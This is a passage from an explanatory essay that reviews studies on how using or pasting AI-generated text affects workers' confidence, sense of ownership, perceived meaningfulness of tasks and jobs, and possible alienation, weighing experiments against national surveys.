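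The third experiment tested reading comprehension instead of fractions, using practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. After five questions with or without AI, the AI group answered 76% of the final three correctly, compared with 89% in the control group. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%. Both differences were significant. Liu and colleagues counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The analysis included 168 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain (*d* = 0.42, interval 0.11 to 0.73), but the result makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to arithmetic.

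These results suggest that lower confidence after copying answers can be accurate. People who had relied on AI were less likely, on average, to solve the next problem alone. This doesn't mean that AI had damaged their abilities, because the control group had just practised up to a dozen similar problems, with the correct solution shown after each mistake, and practice improves performance on fractions. People who write for a living have less to gain from one more exercise, so I expect pasting AI output to affect the quality of their next text less.

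Skipping is closer to what Bandura predicted, which is that people who doubt their ability give up sooner. Liu and colleagues recorded answers and skips but not confidence, so they can't show that doubt was the reason. They suggest that working unaided may feel slower and more tiresome after AI has finished tasks in seconds. They also suggest that people who never work through problems alone may not learn what they are capable of, which is close to the idea of missed mastery. Bored participants with nothing to lose by skipping would produce the same data.

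Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, so they don't know whether the effects last for hours or build up over months of use. Their assistant gave complete answers on demand. The results for people who asked for hints tentatively suggest that an assistant that guided people with questions might do less harm.

### Why surveys can find higher confidence

Baldeo's correlational study from April 2026 seems to fit the experiment, since people who challenged AI suggestions were more confident. But their confidence may have led them to challenge the suggestions. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues interpreted their own survey this way, treating confidence as the predictor and critical thinking as the result.

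A survey from China appears to conflict with the experiment. In *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, Sun, Hu and Su (2026) questioned 516 knowledge workers, mostly at technology firms, in three waves two weeks apart. Those who reported more collaboration with AI in the first wave reported higher creative self-efficacy in the second (*r* = 0.35). At that correlation, differences in one measure account for about 12% of the differences in the other.

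Sun and colleagues, however, measured a different kind of confidence. They asked people whether they were good at proposing novel ideas and solving problems creatively, but did not ask them to imagine working without AI. A marketing manager who develops campaigns with a chatbot every day could rate herself highly on those questions and still dread writing one without it.

"Collaboration" also has a broader meaning in the survey. Workers rated how much AI took part in their work, for example in making forecasts. Someone who pasted every forecast from a chatbot could score as high as someone who used the chatbot to test their own forecasts, so the survey can't show that collaborative use is better for confidence than passive use.

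The three waves do not establish that AI raised anyone's confidence, because Sun and colleagues measured each attitude only once and could not track whether it changed. Confident, inventive employees may take up AI more readily, and managers may give them more interesting work to use it on. The researchers also recruited through participants' contacts, which could have brought in clusters of like-minded colleagues.

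AI might still raise self-efficacy in ordinary jobs. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* argues that employees who complete a difficult task with AI take the success as evidence that they are becoming more competent. This argument relies on Bandura's idea of mastery, which also explains why pasting might leave people less confident. The two explanations differ on whether people credit the success to themselves or to the tool. An accountant doesn't usually feel incompetent because a spreadsheet does the adding, and an employee who has worked with AI for a year may come to see AI the same way. Lee and colleagues' question can't measure that kind of confidence because it is about working without AI.

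People can also gain confidence when AI teaches them to do a task instead of doing it for them. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools seven randomised trials, with 609 participants, of personalised learning aids built on language models. Students who used the aids had higher self-efficacy or confidence than the comparison groups, by an average of 0.91 standard deviations. The reviewers rate the certainty of this estimate as very low, and the trials varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from almost nothing (0.05) to nearly twice the average (1.77).

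## Feeling that the work is one's own

Unlike confidence, which is a belief about oneself, ownership is a feeling about a particular thing. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova define psychological ownership as the state of feeling that something, or a piece of it, is "theirs". The thing doesn't have to be physical. They cite 1933 observations of young children who believed that a nursery rhyme was theirs if they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission. Adults can feel much the same way about an idea they raised in a meeting.

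*The State of Psychological Ownership*, a later article by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, traces the feeling to people's wish to be effective, to express who they are and to have a place of their own. The feeling isn't always good for an employer. A manager with a strong sense of ownership may refuse to share information or decisions, which Pierce and colleagues compare to a child refusing to share toys with a younger sister. Colleagues might also find it easier to edit a press release that nobody feels attached to.

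### Signing a report someone else wrote

A department head who signs an annual report written by a consultant may feel that the report has nothing to do with her, even though her name is on the cover, her employer probably owns the copyright, and she will have to answer for any errors. The consultant may feel that the report is entirely theirs, despite having no rights in the text and getting no credit for it.

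People who use AI can be in the department head's position. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) summarises a study in which Draxler and colleagues asked participants to write postcards with an AI assistant. When the assistant wrote the whole message, participants felt little ownership of it, but they didn't credit the AI as its author either.

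Questionnaires don't always separate feeling that the work is one's own from feeling responsible for it. Ma and colleagues asked whether the preparation felt like the participant's own work, whether it reflected their own reasoning, and whether they felt responsible for its content, then averaged the three answers. The department head would agree with the last and reject the other two, so her average would understate how detached she felt. Joshi and Vogel's measure also includes responsibility.

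### How a text comes to feel like one's own

*Optimized but Unowned* lists the three routes by which, according to the theory, people come to feel ownership of a thing: controlling it, knowing it intimately and investing themselves in it. A personnel officer who pastes an AI announcement of a new parental leave policy has controlled only whether to accept or refuse the text, and has invested a few minutes and perhaps none of her own ideas. She needn't know the text well either, because she can send it without reading it closely. The lawyer who checks an AI-drafted clause against the statute does know the text intimately, but has had little control over it and has put none of their own ideas into it.

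If the officer drafts the announcement first, she decides what to tell staff and in what order, and she knows why each sentence is there. This is still true if AI then corrects her grammar, but if it replaces most of her sentences, she may know the final version little better than if she had pasted it from AI. Penn State does not report how much of the collaborative group's drafts remained in the final versions.

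A long prompt falls in between. The officer who writes 150 words on who qualifies, which questions staff will ask and what tone to take has thought about the announcement and controlled much of its content. But she hasn't chosen the wording, and she has to read the announcement to learn what it says.

### The largest of the three losses

Penn State reports that ownership was nearly 20% lower after passive use than after manual writing, about twice the loss in self-efficacy or meaningfulness. One would expect ownership to fall more. A professional's confidence rests partly on years of earlier work, but her ownership of a text depends on how she produced it, and copying it from AI weakens all three routes to ownership.

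The loss may even seem small, since the passive group hadn't written the text. If the manual writers had averaged 5.91 out of 7, like the group without AI in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a 20% gap would put the passive group at about 4.7, still above the midpoint of 4. Perhaps some of them felt that choosing to submit the text made it partly theirs, or confused ownership with responsibility.

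Penn State reports that the losses of confidence and meaning carried over to the second task, but doesn't report whether the loss of ownership did. This doesn't establish that ownership recovered, but it might have, because the participants who had pasted AI output planned and wrote the second text themselves. Doubts about one's ability can carry over from one text to the next, but people have no obvious reason to disown a text they have just written because the previous one came from a chatbot.

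Asking the pasters about their first text again would be a different test, and their sense of ownership seems less likely to recover there. In *Optimized but Unowned*, people rated their ownership of goals that AI had written for them at 4.19 out of 7 on the first day. Those who returned two weeks later gave the same goals almost the same rating, 4.23.

### Making people write longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel had earlier set minimum prompt lengths and linked longer prompts to more ownership. They then tested whether software could encourage long prompts without requiring them. They asked 29 people on Prolific to write prompts for short stories in three versions of a chatbot. One had an ordinary submit button, one made participants hold the button down for up to a minute, and one made them move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The more words participants wrote, the less holding or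 sliding they had to do, and at 150 words they could submit at once.

| Version | Median prompt length (words) | Median ownership (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 | 28.25 |
| Hold the button | 35 | 41 |
| Move the slider | 49 | 47.5 |

Both awkward versions significantly increased prompt length and participants' sense of ownership. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the gain could have come from participants getting used to the task or more interested in it. Joshi and Vogel acknowledge this drawback, but they chose the order because participants who used the slider first might have kept writing long prompts afterward. The study also had no group that wrote stories by hand, so it can't show how much longer prompts restored the sense of ownership lost by using AI.

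Ownership was only weakly correlated with the number of words (0.28), and more strongly with how mentally demanding participants found the task (0.50). In a second experiment, 30 new participants used the same three versions, but the software also suggested ways to expand the prompt, phrased as questions. Median prompts in the two awkward versions grew to more than 150 words, yet ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. Participants may have done less of the thinking themselves because of the suggestions. The comparison may also have been too small to detect an increase. With about 30 people in each experiment, the chance of detecting a difference reached 80% only if the difference was about *d* = 0.7 or more, and median ownership in the version with the held button did rise from 41 to 59.

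### Goals that AI wrote

*Optimized but Unowned* reports an experiment on personal goals, which are useless unless the person acts on them, whereas office texts often need nothing more from the writer once they are sent. The researchers asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. They then randomly assigned participants either to write three goals for themselves or to receive three that GPT-5.2 had drawn from their text. The AI group had to retype their goals word for word so that both groups did some typing.

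The AI's goals were better by the usual standards, such as being specific and having a deadline, and averaged 4.69 out of 5, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. But people who wrote their own goals rated their ownership at 6.22 out of 7, while the AI group's rating was about a third lower, at 4.19, a very large difference (*d* = 1.38). Two weeks later, 332 people answered a second survey. Among them, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, against 46.6% of the AI group.

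People who felt more ownership on the first day were more likely to have acted. The researchers estimate that ownership accounts for 32% of the effect of authorship on action, though the margin of error is so wide that the true share could be close to zero. They measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, and argue that this makes the direction of cause clear. It does rule out action causing the earlier ownership, but something else could have caused both. For example, the AI guessed people's ambitions from an account of their past year, and some of its guesses were probably poor. Someone who receives a goal she doesn't care about won't feel that it is hers or act on it. People in the AI group agreed much less that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.92 against 6.30).

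This makes the result harder to apply to office writing. The personnel officer who pastes an announcement usually knows what it has to achieve and may never have to deal with it again. A better parallel would be a manager who pastes an AI-written plan for her own team and then has to carry it out for a year.

The AI's goals reduced people's sense of ownership most among those who started with low confidence in their general abilities. The resulting loss of commitment was about 55% larger for people one standard deviation below average in confidence than for people one standard deviation above it. If passive use also lowers confidence, as Lee and colleagues found, people who paste often might become more prone to feeling detached from what they paste. Neither study followed anyone long enough to test this.

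The researchers recommend that people write the first draft themselves and use AI to suggest revisions, because all three routes to ownership depend on writing that draft. They didn't test this advice, since nobody in their experiment revised a draft with AI.

### Steering the AI without writing

Ma and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on collaboration to preserve ownership. Their participants prepared to negotiate food deliveries with a militia member who controlled access to a refugee camp, and had 15 documents to read, totaling nearly 7,000 words. One group had only the documents and a notepad, another also had a chatbot, and a third had the chatbot and a finished AI analysis of what each side wanted, where they agreed and what deal might work.

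The fourth group started with an empty copy of the same analysis sheet. Participants chose what to ask the chatbot, and the AI filled in the sheet from the conversation. They could accept or reject any changes the AI later proposed to existing entries. This is much closer to working with AI than to pasting its output. If being in charge makes work feel like one's own, this group should have felt more ownership than the group that received the finished analysis.

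| Preparation | People analysed | Completed the study | Ownership (1–7) | Sense of control (1–7) | Effort of preparing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 181 | 48% | 5.91 | 5.04 | 6.39 |
| Chatbot | 260 | 55% | 5.52 | 5.11 | 6.35 |
| Finished AI analysis | 206 | 45% | 5.23 | 5.12 | 6.55 |
| Analysis built step by step | 153 | 45% | 5.10 | 5.11 | 6.17 |

People who built the analysis step by step felt slightly less ownership than the comparison group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance (*g* = −0.08). Given the group sizes, the 95% interval is about −0.29 to 0.13. Unless drop-out distorted the comparison, building the analysis step by step might have lowered ownership somewhat, but is unlikely to have raised it by more than a trivial amount. Overall, people felt less ownership with AI than without it (*g* = −0.42), and less in the two groups with an analysis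 sheet than in the chatbot group (*g* = −0.23). Sense of control hardly varied, and people with AI felt as free as the others to decide how to prepare.

The chatbot group may have felt more ownership partly because about 18% of its members never used the chatbot, whereas everyone in the finished-analysis group had the AI's work in front of them from the start.

The uneven drop-out weakens some of these comparisons more than others. The chatbot group had the highest completion rate, so its participants may have differed from the rest in patience or interest. The two groups with analysis sheets finished at almost the same rate, so comparing them is safer, although different kinds of people could still have quit each one. Ma and colleagues asked about ownership after participants had spent up to 17 minutes answering questions about the case without the AI. Writing those answers may have made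 everyone feel more ownership and narrowed the gaps between groups.

*Vibe Interventions* supports the same conclusion. The researchers had AI build small apps to help people with goals such as walking more, and let 120 participants revise their app by describing the changes they wanted. Another 120 could not revise theirs. Being able to revise had no detectable effect on ownership, and those who revised more felt less of it, perhaps because people with disappointing apps kept trying to fix them. Telling the AI about the participant's interests before it built the app did raise ownership. This doesn't fit the three routes neatly, because intimate knowledge in the theory means that the owner knows the thing well, and here the AI was given information about the owner. The result fits better with the idea that people feel ownership of things that express who they are.

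### Why drafting first might work better

The collaborative group in the experiment by Lee and colleagues may have kept its sense of ownership because its members had control over the words, not just the process. Someone who directs an AI analysis chooses the questions, but the AI writes most of the answers. When people draft first, they already have a text that feels like their own, and they decide whether the AI's changes improve it. Ma and colleagues also distinguish directing work from authoring it, and suggest that AI could provide a structure for people to fill with their own writing.

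Joshi and Vogel cite some writing research that supports this. Li and colleagues found that people felt less ownership when AI wrote for them than when it edited their writing, though participants were still willing to accept lower pay in exchange for AI's help. Lehmann and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them.

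Alternatively, drafting first may also lower ownership, and the experiment by Lee and colleagues may have been too small to detect the loss. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot group's ownership was about 0.31 standard deviations below that of the group without AI. With about 90 people in each group, an experiment would miss a loss of that size about 45% of the time, so the evidence that drafting first fully protects ownership is weak.

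### Whether effort explains the loss

People tend to value things more if they have worked hard for them, which psychologists call effort justification. A well-known example is the "IKEA effect", in which people place a higher value on furniture they have assembled themselves. Perhaps pasted text feels less like one's own simply because pasting is easy. One of Joshi and Vogel's participants said that moving the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". If effort alone were enough, making the software more tedious would also make the work feel more like one's own.

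The other experiments suggest that effort alone isn't enough to create a feeling of ownership. People in *Optimized but Unowned* retyped about a hundred words of AI-written goals and still felt little ownership of them. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, preparing with AI felt as effortful on average as preparing without it (*g* = −0.02), but people felt less ownership. The group that received the finished analysis reported the most effort, probably because they had more to read. Effort seems to matter more when it goes into deciding what the work should say.

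Carson and colleagues tested effort justification more directly, though with a weaker design. Across three studies, they asked 651 people in the United States and Britain to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, then rate how authentic, or true to themselves, they had felt while making each. Authenticity is related to ownership but not the same, since a person can feel that a spreadsheet is hers without feeling that it expresses her. In every study, participants felt less authentic when making the AI-assisted work, by 0.85 to 1.24 points out of 7.

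In the second study, 250 British participants also rated the effort each work had taken, which averaged 5.39 for work made alone and 3.86 for work made with AI. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for effort, the gaps in motivation and perceived quality disappeared, so these seem to depend on how hard people thought they had worked. The gaps in authenticity and in how far the work reflected its maker remained.

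Participants rated their effort from memory, and if those ratings were inaccurate, adjusting for them would leave some of the effect of effort in the figures. Carson and colleagues call their studies experiments, but they didn't assign anyone to create with or without AI. People may have recalled a cherished project as the work they made alone and something they quickly tried out as the one they made with AI. In the second study, 59 of the works people made alone were crafts, hobbies or home projects, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted ones.

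Carson and colleagues propose that love explains the gap in authenticity, and they measured it with statements such as "It contains love". In the second study, love accounted statistically for about 55% of the gap. In the third, they tried to change it by prompting some people to recall what they had felt passionate about in the work they made alone, and others to recall what they had felt indifferent to. Neither love nor authenticity differed significantly between the two groups, so whether love causes the feeling of authenticity remains untested.

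One result from the second study seems to count against the idea that drafting first protects people's sense of authenticity. Participants rated how central AI had been to the work, from little or no role to creating almost all of it. Those who gave AI a larger role felt only slightly less authentic (*r* = −0.13), and differences in AI's role accounted for less than 2% of the differences in authenticity. Carson and colleagues infer that any degree of AI use seems to reduce authenticity. If so, a person who drafts first would lose nearly as much authenticity as one who pastes. But participants were recalling different kinds of work, made at different times and for different reasons, and this variety could easily hide a stronger effect of how they had used AI.

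## Meaningful tasks and meaningful work

A person can feel that a text is entirely their own and still find writing it meaningless. Nikolova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of meaning. Task meaningfulness is how significant, purposeful or valuable a particular activity seems to the person doing it. Work meaningfulness is the person's judgement of their job as a whole, which reflects how much autonomy, sense of competence and connection with other people it gives them.

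A hospice nurse may find restocking gloves after each shift dull and nearly pointless, yet consider her job one of the most worthwhile there is. She would lose little if a machine did the restocking. An analyst may spend an absorbing week building a dashboard of staff turnover that nobody opens. He will probably call the task meaningful as long as he believes managers are using the dashboard, even though it helps no one.

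Whether work is useful to others depends on how it affects them, so the analyst's own ratings can't establish it, but his beliefs about it still matter. Nikolova and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told some participants that their work would help others or be used, and told other participants that it would be ignored or thrown away. Those who thought their work mattered tried harder, produced more, and in some cases accepted lower pay.

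Participants in all three conditions of the experiment by Lee and colleagues wrote for researchers, so their texts presumably had no practical use to anyone. Any meaning they found must have come from the writing itself or from imagining that someone would read the result. In an office, an announcement about parental leave informs staff whether a person or an AI wrote it. A personnel officer who cares mainly about informing them may therefore lose less meaning by pasting AI output than the participants did.

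### A tenth less meaning

Pasting lowered perceived meaningfulness by nearly 10% relative to manual writing, and the gap persisted after the second task. Penn State calls this measure "work meaningfulness" and defines it as how far people see their work as purposeful and significant. "Their work" could mean the text they had just finished or their job. Participants answered the questions right after each text, twice in half an hour, so they were probably rating the task. A drop in the meaningfulness of their jobs would be much more surprising, because a few minutes of pasting would have changed how they saw their careers.

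Penn State wrote in its headline that passive use "increases feelings of work meaninglessness", and in its opening paragraph that pasting can make people find their work meaningless. The headline can be defended as literally true if meaning and meaninglessness are two ends of one scale, but people can find work less meaningful without finding it meaningless. Nikolova and colleagues' participants rated the task of judging advertising slogans at about 5 out of 7 for meaning before they began. If the manual writers had given a similar rating, a 10% gap would put the pasters at 4.5, above the midpoint of 4. Some participants may have found the exercise meaningless, but Penn State doesn't report how many.

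The pasters also found the second text less meaningful, which is odd because they wrote it themselves. Perhaps writing it without AI felt unnecessary after they had watched AI finish a similar text in seconds. Nikolova and colleagues argue that the same task can mean more or less to people depending on whether they think their contribution is necessary. If so, the pasters could have thought the second exercise unnecessary without thinking any less of their jobs. However, the collaborative group had also seen what AI could do and apparently didn't react this way, perhaps because its members had concluded from the first task that their own drafts were worth having.

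### What alienation means

Yin predicts that employees who rely passively on AI will feel "very alienated from their work" in the long term. This prediction goes well beyond the 10% gap in ratings.

Philosophers use "alienation" for a problematic separation between a person and something that belongs with them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation*. In its example, an architect can be indifferent to the constitutional relationship between Niue and New Zealand without being alienated, but she would be alienated if she stopped caring about the design of buildings, her lifelong vocation. Likewise, a personnel officer who doesn't mind who words the notice about the car park isn't alienated, but one who took the job because she loves writing might be if she spent most of her time pasting AI output.

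The best-known account is Karl Marx's. As *Revisiting Marx's Concept of Alienation* summarises it, workers under capitalism are alienated in four ways. The product of their labour becomes an alien object with power over them, and the activity of working seems not to belong to them. They are also cut off from other people and from their "species-being", roughly their nature as human beings. In the encyclopedia's outline of Marx's view, unalienated work is freely chosen, develops a person's human powers, and is meant to satisfy the needs of other people, who appreciate it.

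Marx would probably have seen little difference between the pasters and the manual writers. Both groups produced what a researcher told them to, for pay, and then handed it over. A Marxist could still object to pasting because it removes the skill that manual writers exercise, but on this view an employee who writes every word herself may already be alienated.

The experiment could not have tested Marx's claim, because alienation in his sense doesn't depend on how people feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objective alienation. Someone whose life never develops her capacities is objectively alienated even if she enjoys it. Marx suggested in one passage that capitalists are at ease in their estrangement, and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse feared that whole populations in rich countries had become content in the same way. Someone who pastes AI output, enjoys the task and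 is pleased with the text could also be objectively alienated, even if her questionnaire scores were high.

Yin, though, is predicting how employees will feel, which is subjective alienation. The closest match in the encyclopedia is the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's account of alienation as a failure to experience one's actions and projects as one's own. It can take the form of powerlessness, of being unable to identify with one's role, of finding one's own desires foreign, or of indifference to what one used to care about. Low ownership and low meaning resemble parts of this, but Jaeggi is describing systematic disruptions in how people relate to their own lives, and someone can feel little ownership of a single press release without any such disruption. Neither the study's press release nor its abstract mentions a measure of alienation.

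### From one text to a whole job

Getting from the experiment to Yin's prediction takes several steps.

| Step | Evidence from the experiment |
|---|---|
| Pasting makes a writing task less meaningful | Direct: ratings nearly 10% below manual writing |
| The loss carries over to the next task | Direct, but for one text, minutes later |
| Repeated pasting makes the whole job less meaningful | None |
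| The worker becomes alienated | None |

The third step may look like simple addition. Suppose the meaning of a job is the average meaning of its tasks, with each task weighted by how much it counts:

job meaning = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

Here each *m* is the meaning of one task, and the weights *w* add up to 1. If each task's weight were its share of working hours, the effect would be small. The average American who uses AI at work spends about 12% of working time with it. Even if all of that time were pasting and every pasted task lost 10% of its meaning, the job would lose only 1.2%. The carry-over effect could raise the loss to about 5% if it reached all of a person's unaided writing and that writing took up half the week. But the effect was measured over minutes and would have to last for days, and people may get used to pasting and mind it less.

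Hours are often a poor measure of how much a task matters. For the hospice nurse, ten minutes with a frightened patient can matter more than a day of paperwork. If people hand over the tasks they value most, a calculation based on hours will therefore understate the loss. There is some reason to worry that they might. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers and developers about 171 tasks, then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 computer-assisted tasks. They found that the tasks workers associate with agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI. But most of those ratings are a model's estimates of what workers would have answered, and exposure means that AI could affect a task, not that anyone has handed it over.

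The sum also leaves out how people use the time they save. An officer who pastes the car-park notice and spends the hour with a bereaved colleague may end up with a more meaningful job. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* divides meaningful work into five dimensions (task integrity, skill cultivation, task significance, autonomy and belongingness) and argues that AI can help as well as harm. Pasting an announcement probably does most damage to the writer's skills and autonomy, but it needn't make the announcement less significant to its readers.

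The follow-up survey by Lee and colleagues, described as a "real-world survey" in the abstract in beSpacific, can't show that pasting AI output makes employees find their jobs less meaningful. Employees who already find their jobs pointless have good reason to paste, so those who paste could report less meaning even if pasting had no effect on how they saw their jobs.

### When only the label changes

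Nikolova and colleagues examined a narrower question, whether work loses meaning just because people believe AI did the creative part. They recruited 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, and told them that many people drink too little water. Participants rated how meaningful it would be to evaluate slogans for a health campaign. They then judged three slogans, which the researchers attributed at random to AI marketing software or a marketing professional. Afterward, they rated the task's meaning again and could suggest their own slogan.

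This design holds constant almost everything that differed between pasting and manual writing. Both groups read the same words, did the same work and had the same control over the result, so a difference in their ratings can come only from what they believed about the author. The study can't measure the effect of using AI, because nobody used it.

The loss of 0.07 standard deviations in task meaning, which compares changes between the two ratings, is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.13 to almost none. Neither country's result was significant by itself, and when the researchers compared final ratings instead of changes, the effect was 0.05 standard deviations and not significant at the 5% level. Participants had clearly noticed the label, because it lowered their trust in the author's ability to write good slogans by about 0.37 standard deviations,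 but it seems to have affected their view of their own task much less.

Some people may feel that checking slogans is trivial once a machine has done the creative part. Others may think a machine's work especially needs a human check, which would make their task more important. These reactions could partly cancel out. Nikolova and colleagues thought either reaction might be stronger and didn't predict a direction.

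The researchers also checked whether some groups reacted more strongly. In the Netherlands, the label lowered meaning by 0.22 points among less conscientious people and had almost no effect on the rest. This was the only significant result among 20 comparisons involving personality, and chance alone would be expected to produce one. In the United States, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

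The AI label had a more striking effect on behaviour. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, and the label reduced this share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13% of that figure. Most of the fall came from the Dutch sample, where it was about 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 in the American one. The gap between the countries could be chance (*p* = 0.25), so the study isn't good evidence that Dutch people are more easily discouraged. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson with an apparently opposite result. People who believed that AI had written a short story transcribed about 19% more words in a later task, but the comparison included only those who had agreed to transcribe in order to read the ending.

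The loss of meaning from pasting in the experiment by Lee and colleagues was probably larger than the effect of the label. With an average of 5 out of 7 and the spread that Nikolova and colleagues found, a 10% gap would be about 0.31 standard deviations, more than four times the label's effect. On those assumptions, most of the loss would come from how people did the task, such as making no effort or having no say over the content, rather than from knowing that AI had written the text. The comparison is rough because knowing that AI wrote one's own announcement may feel worse than knowing that it wrote a stranger's slogan.

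Nikolova and colleagues had participants rate the task before and after doing it. Dutch participants who believed a professional had written the slogans rated it 0.47 points lower afterward, a drop about six times the effect of the AI label in that country. The task may simply have been less interesting than it sounded. Lee and colleagues may not have collected a rating before the task in the Penn State and USC study, so part of their 10% gap could reflect meaning that people gained by writing, rather than meaning that others lost by pasting.

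In *When people think AI did the creative work*, a Brookings summary for general readers, Nikolova and colleagues state that their results "do not show that AI will make work as a whole less meaningful". They add that small effects could build up if workers often see AI-generated output, but their experiment also doesn't test whether effects on single tasks carry over to a whole job.

### Imagined jobs and satisfied workers

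Studies that ask people to imagine a job find larger losses. Nikolova and colleagues describe three experiments by Zhang and Amos (2026), with 157, 166 and 379 American participants. Zhang and Amos drew on interviews with digital artists to describe three ways of doing creative work. A person either did everything, wrote prompts for AI to produce the work, or refined or corrected what AI had produced ("AI mending"). Participants judged both kinds of work with AI to be less meaningful than work done alone, largely because they saw less autonomy in it and fewer chances to use skills. The loss was greatest among people who value work for its own sake.

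The result for mending suggests that editing AI output may not be enough to keep work meaningful. Mending can take plenty of effort and skill, but AI has already done the creative part. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the collaborative group started the work themselves and then used AI, and their ratings held up. Together the two studies suggest that who starts the work affects how meaningful it is. But people are often poor judges of jobs they have only read about. They may picture the creativity an artist would lose and forget the tedious hours she would be spared, or how quickly she would get used to the change. Nikolova and colleagues caution that the effect sizes in such studies can't be compared directly with their own.

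*Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), compared AI-assisted with manual work among 408 participants. AI use reduced perceived meaning and psychological ownership, but less so among participants with high job satisfaction. The researchers suggest that AI most harms the experience of workers who are already less satisfied with their jobs.

The weighted sum assumes that tasks give a job its meaning. The poster's result fits the idea that a good job also gives meaning to its tasks. The hospice nurse can put up with restocking gloves because of what the rest of her work is for. If so, pasting may do little harm in jobs people value and more in jobs they already dislike, which could then become worse. This is speculative because the researchers couldn't assign people to satisfying jobs, and satisfied workers may differ in other ways, such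 as having more interesting tasks or a habit of giving high ratings. The abstract also omits effect sizes and whether participants pasted AI output or worked with it.

### Why national surveys find so little

National surveys generally don't show the signs one might expect if AI were making many people's jobs much less meaningful. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025) used surveys that followed German workers from 2000 to 2020 to compare people in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. Health may even have improved slightly, perhaps because jobs became less physically demanding.

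The answer depends partly on how researchers measure exposure. In an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (2023), the same three economists classified occupations by how many workers reported using AI-type systems at least weekly. On that measure, workers in exposed occupations had become less satisfied with their jobs since 2015, and less satisfied with their lives by about 0.04 standard deviations. Nikolova and colleagues report that the 2025 version also found slightly lower well-being among people who worked directly with AI. Neither version offers much evidence about pasting, because the data end two years before ChatGPT appeared and the 2023 analysis covered only people who had started work before 2000.

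*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees. People who used AI in their own work were somewhat more satisfied with their jobs than people whose workplaces had none, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for things like occupation, education and health. The remaining difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. AI users were also more engaged, meaning enthusiastic, energetic and happily absorbed in their work. The gap was 0.12 standard deviations for all users and 0.36 for the 99 people who considered AI an essential part of their work. This may be partly because enthusiastic employees are the first to try new tools.

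Some surveys do find harm. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, reports a weak association between workplace AI and lower well-being. But its measure of AI includes software that allocates work and tracks staff, so it may count employees who resent being monitored but have never pasted AI output into their work.

These surveys and the experiments can both be right. Only about 9% of the Finnish employees used AI in their own work, and the survey's definition of AI included speech recognition and machine translation. If one in eight of those users regularly pasted AI output, and this lowered their job satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, the average loss among all users would be about 0.04 standard deviations. A survey of this size would detect a loss that small only about one time in nine. Bryson and colleagues warn that so few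 people used AI that the survey may have missed a real link. AI could also take over both dull and satisfying tasks, so that some people's gains offset other people's losses in the average.

One Finnish result fits Yin's suggestion that people who paste AI output come to feel unneeded. Among employees who used AI, 15.5% thought technology might soon replace their work, compared with 5.4% in workplaces without AI. Part of this gap probably exists because AI users tend to have different jobs. Yet AI users were also more engaged on average, so feeling replaceable evidently doesn't stop people from being enthusiastic about their work.

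The German and Finnish studies also measured satisfaction rather than meaning, and the two can differ. A well-paid analyst with pleasant colleagues and short hours may be satisfied with a job that he considers pointless.

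## Enjoyment and satisfaction: a rise, then a fall

In the Penn State and USC experiment, pasting AI output improved two of the five ratings, task enjoyment and outcome satisfaction. Task enjoyment is how pleasant an activity is while it lasts. Outcome satisfaction is how pleased a person is with what they produced, so someone can enjoy baking but be disappointed by the cake. *From Adoption to Continuance*, an interview study of English teachers, defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, not because of outside pressure or for what it brings. Job satisfaction covers the whole job, including pay and colleagues.

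People can enjoy a task more and still find it less meaningful. Suppose a manager has to write a speech for a colleague who is retiring after thirty years. If she pastes one from AI, she has a decent text in five minutes, laughs at two of its jokes and has the evening free. Writing it herself would take an evening of false starts and be less fun, but it would mean more to her because she would spend that time thinking about what he had done for the team.

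Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), an experiment with learners, counts interest and enjoyment as part of intrinsic motivation. Carson and colleagues instead asked people why they had made something and offered reasons such as "To grow and learn new things". The manager with the pasted speech could score high on the first measure and low on the second.

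People can also be pleased with a result without feeling that they achieved it. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), 8 of 13 programming students who used AI said they felt less accomplished, and one described this as "well, I guess I got it done". The software developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) were satisfied with AI mainly when it produced good output or saved them time on repetitive work, but nearly half disagreed that it made their work more fulfilling.

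### The 29% and the 21%

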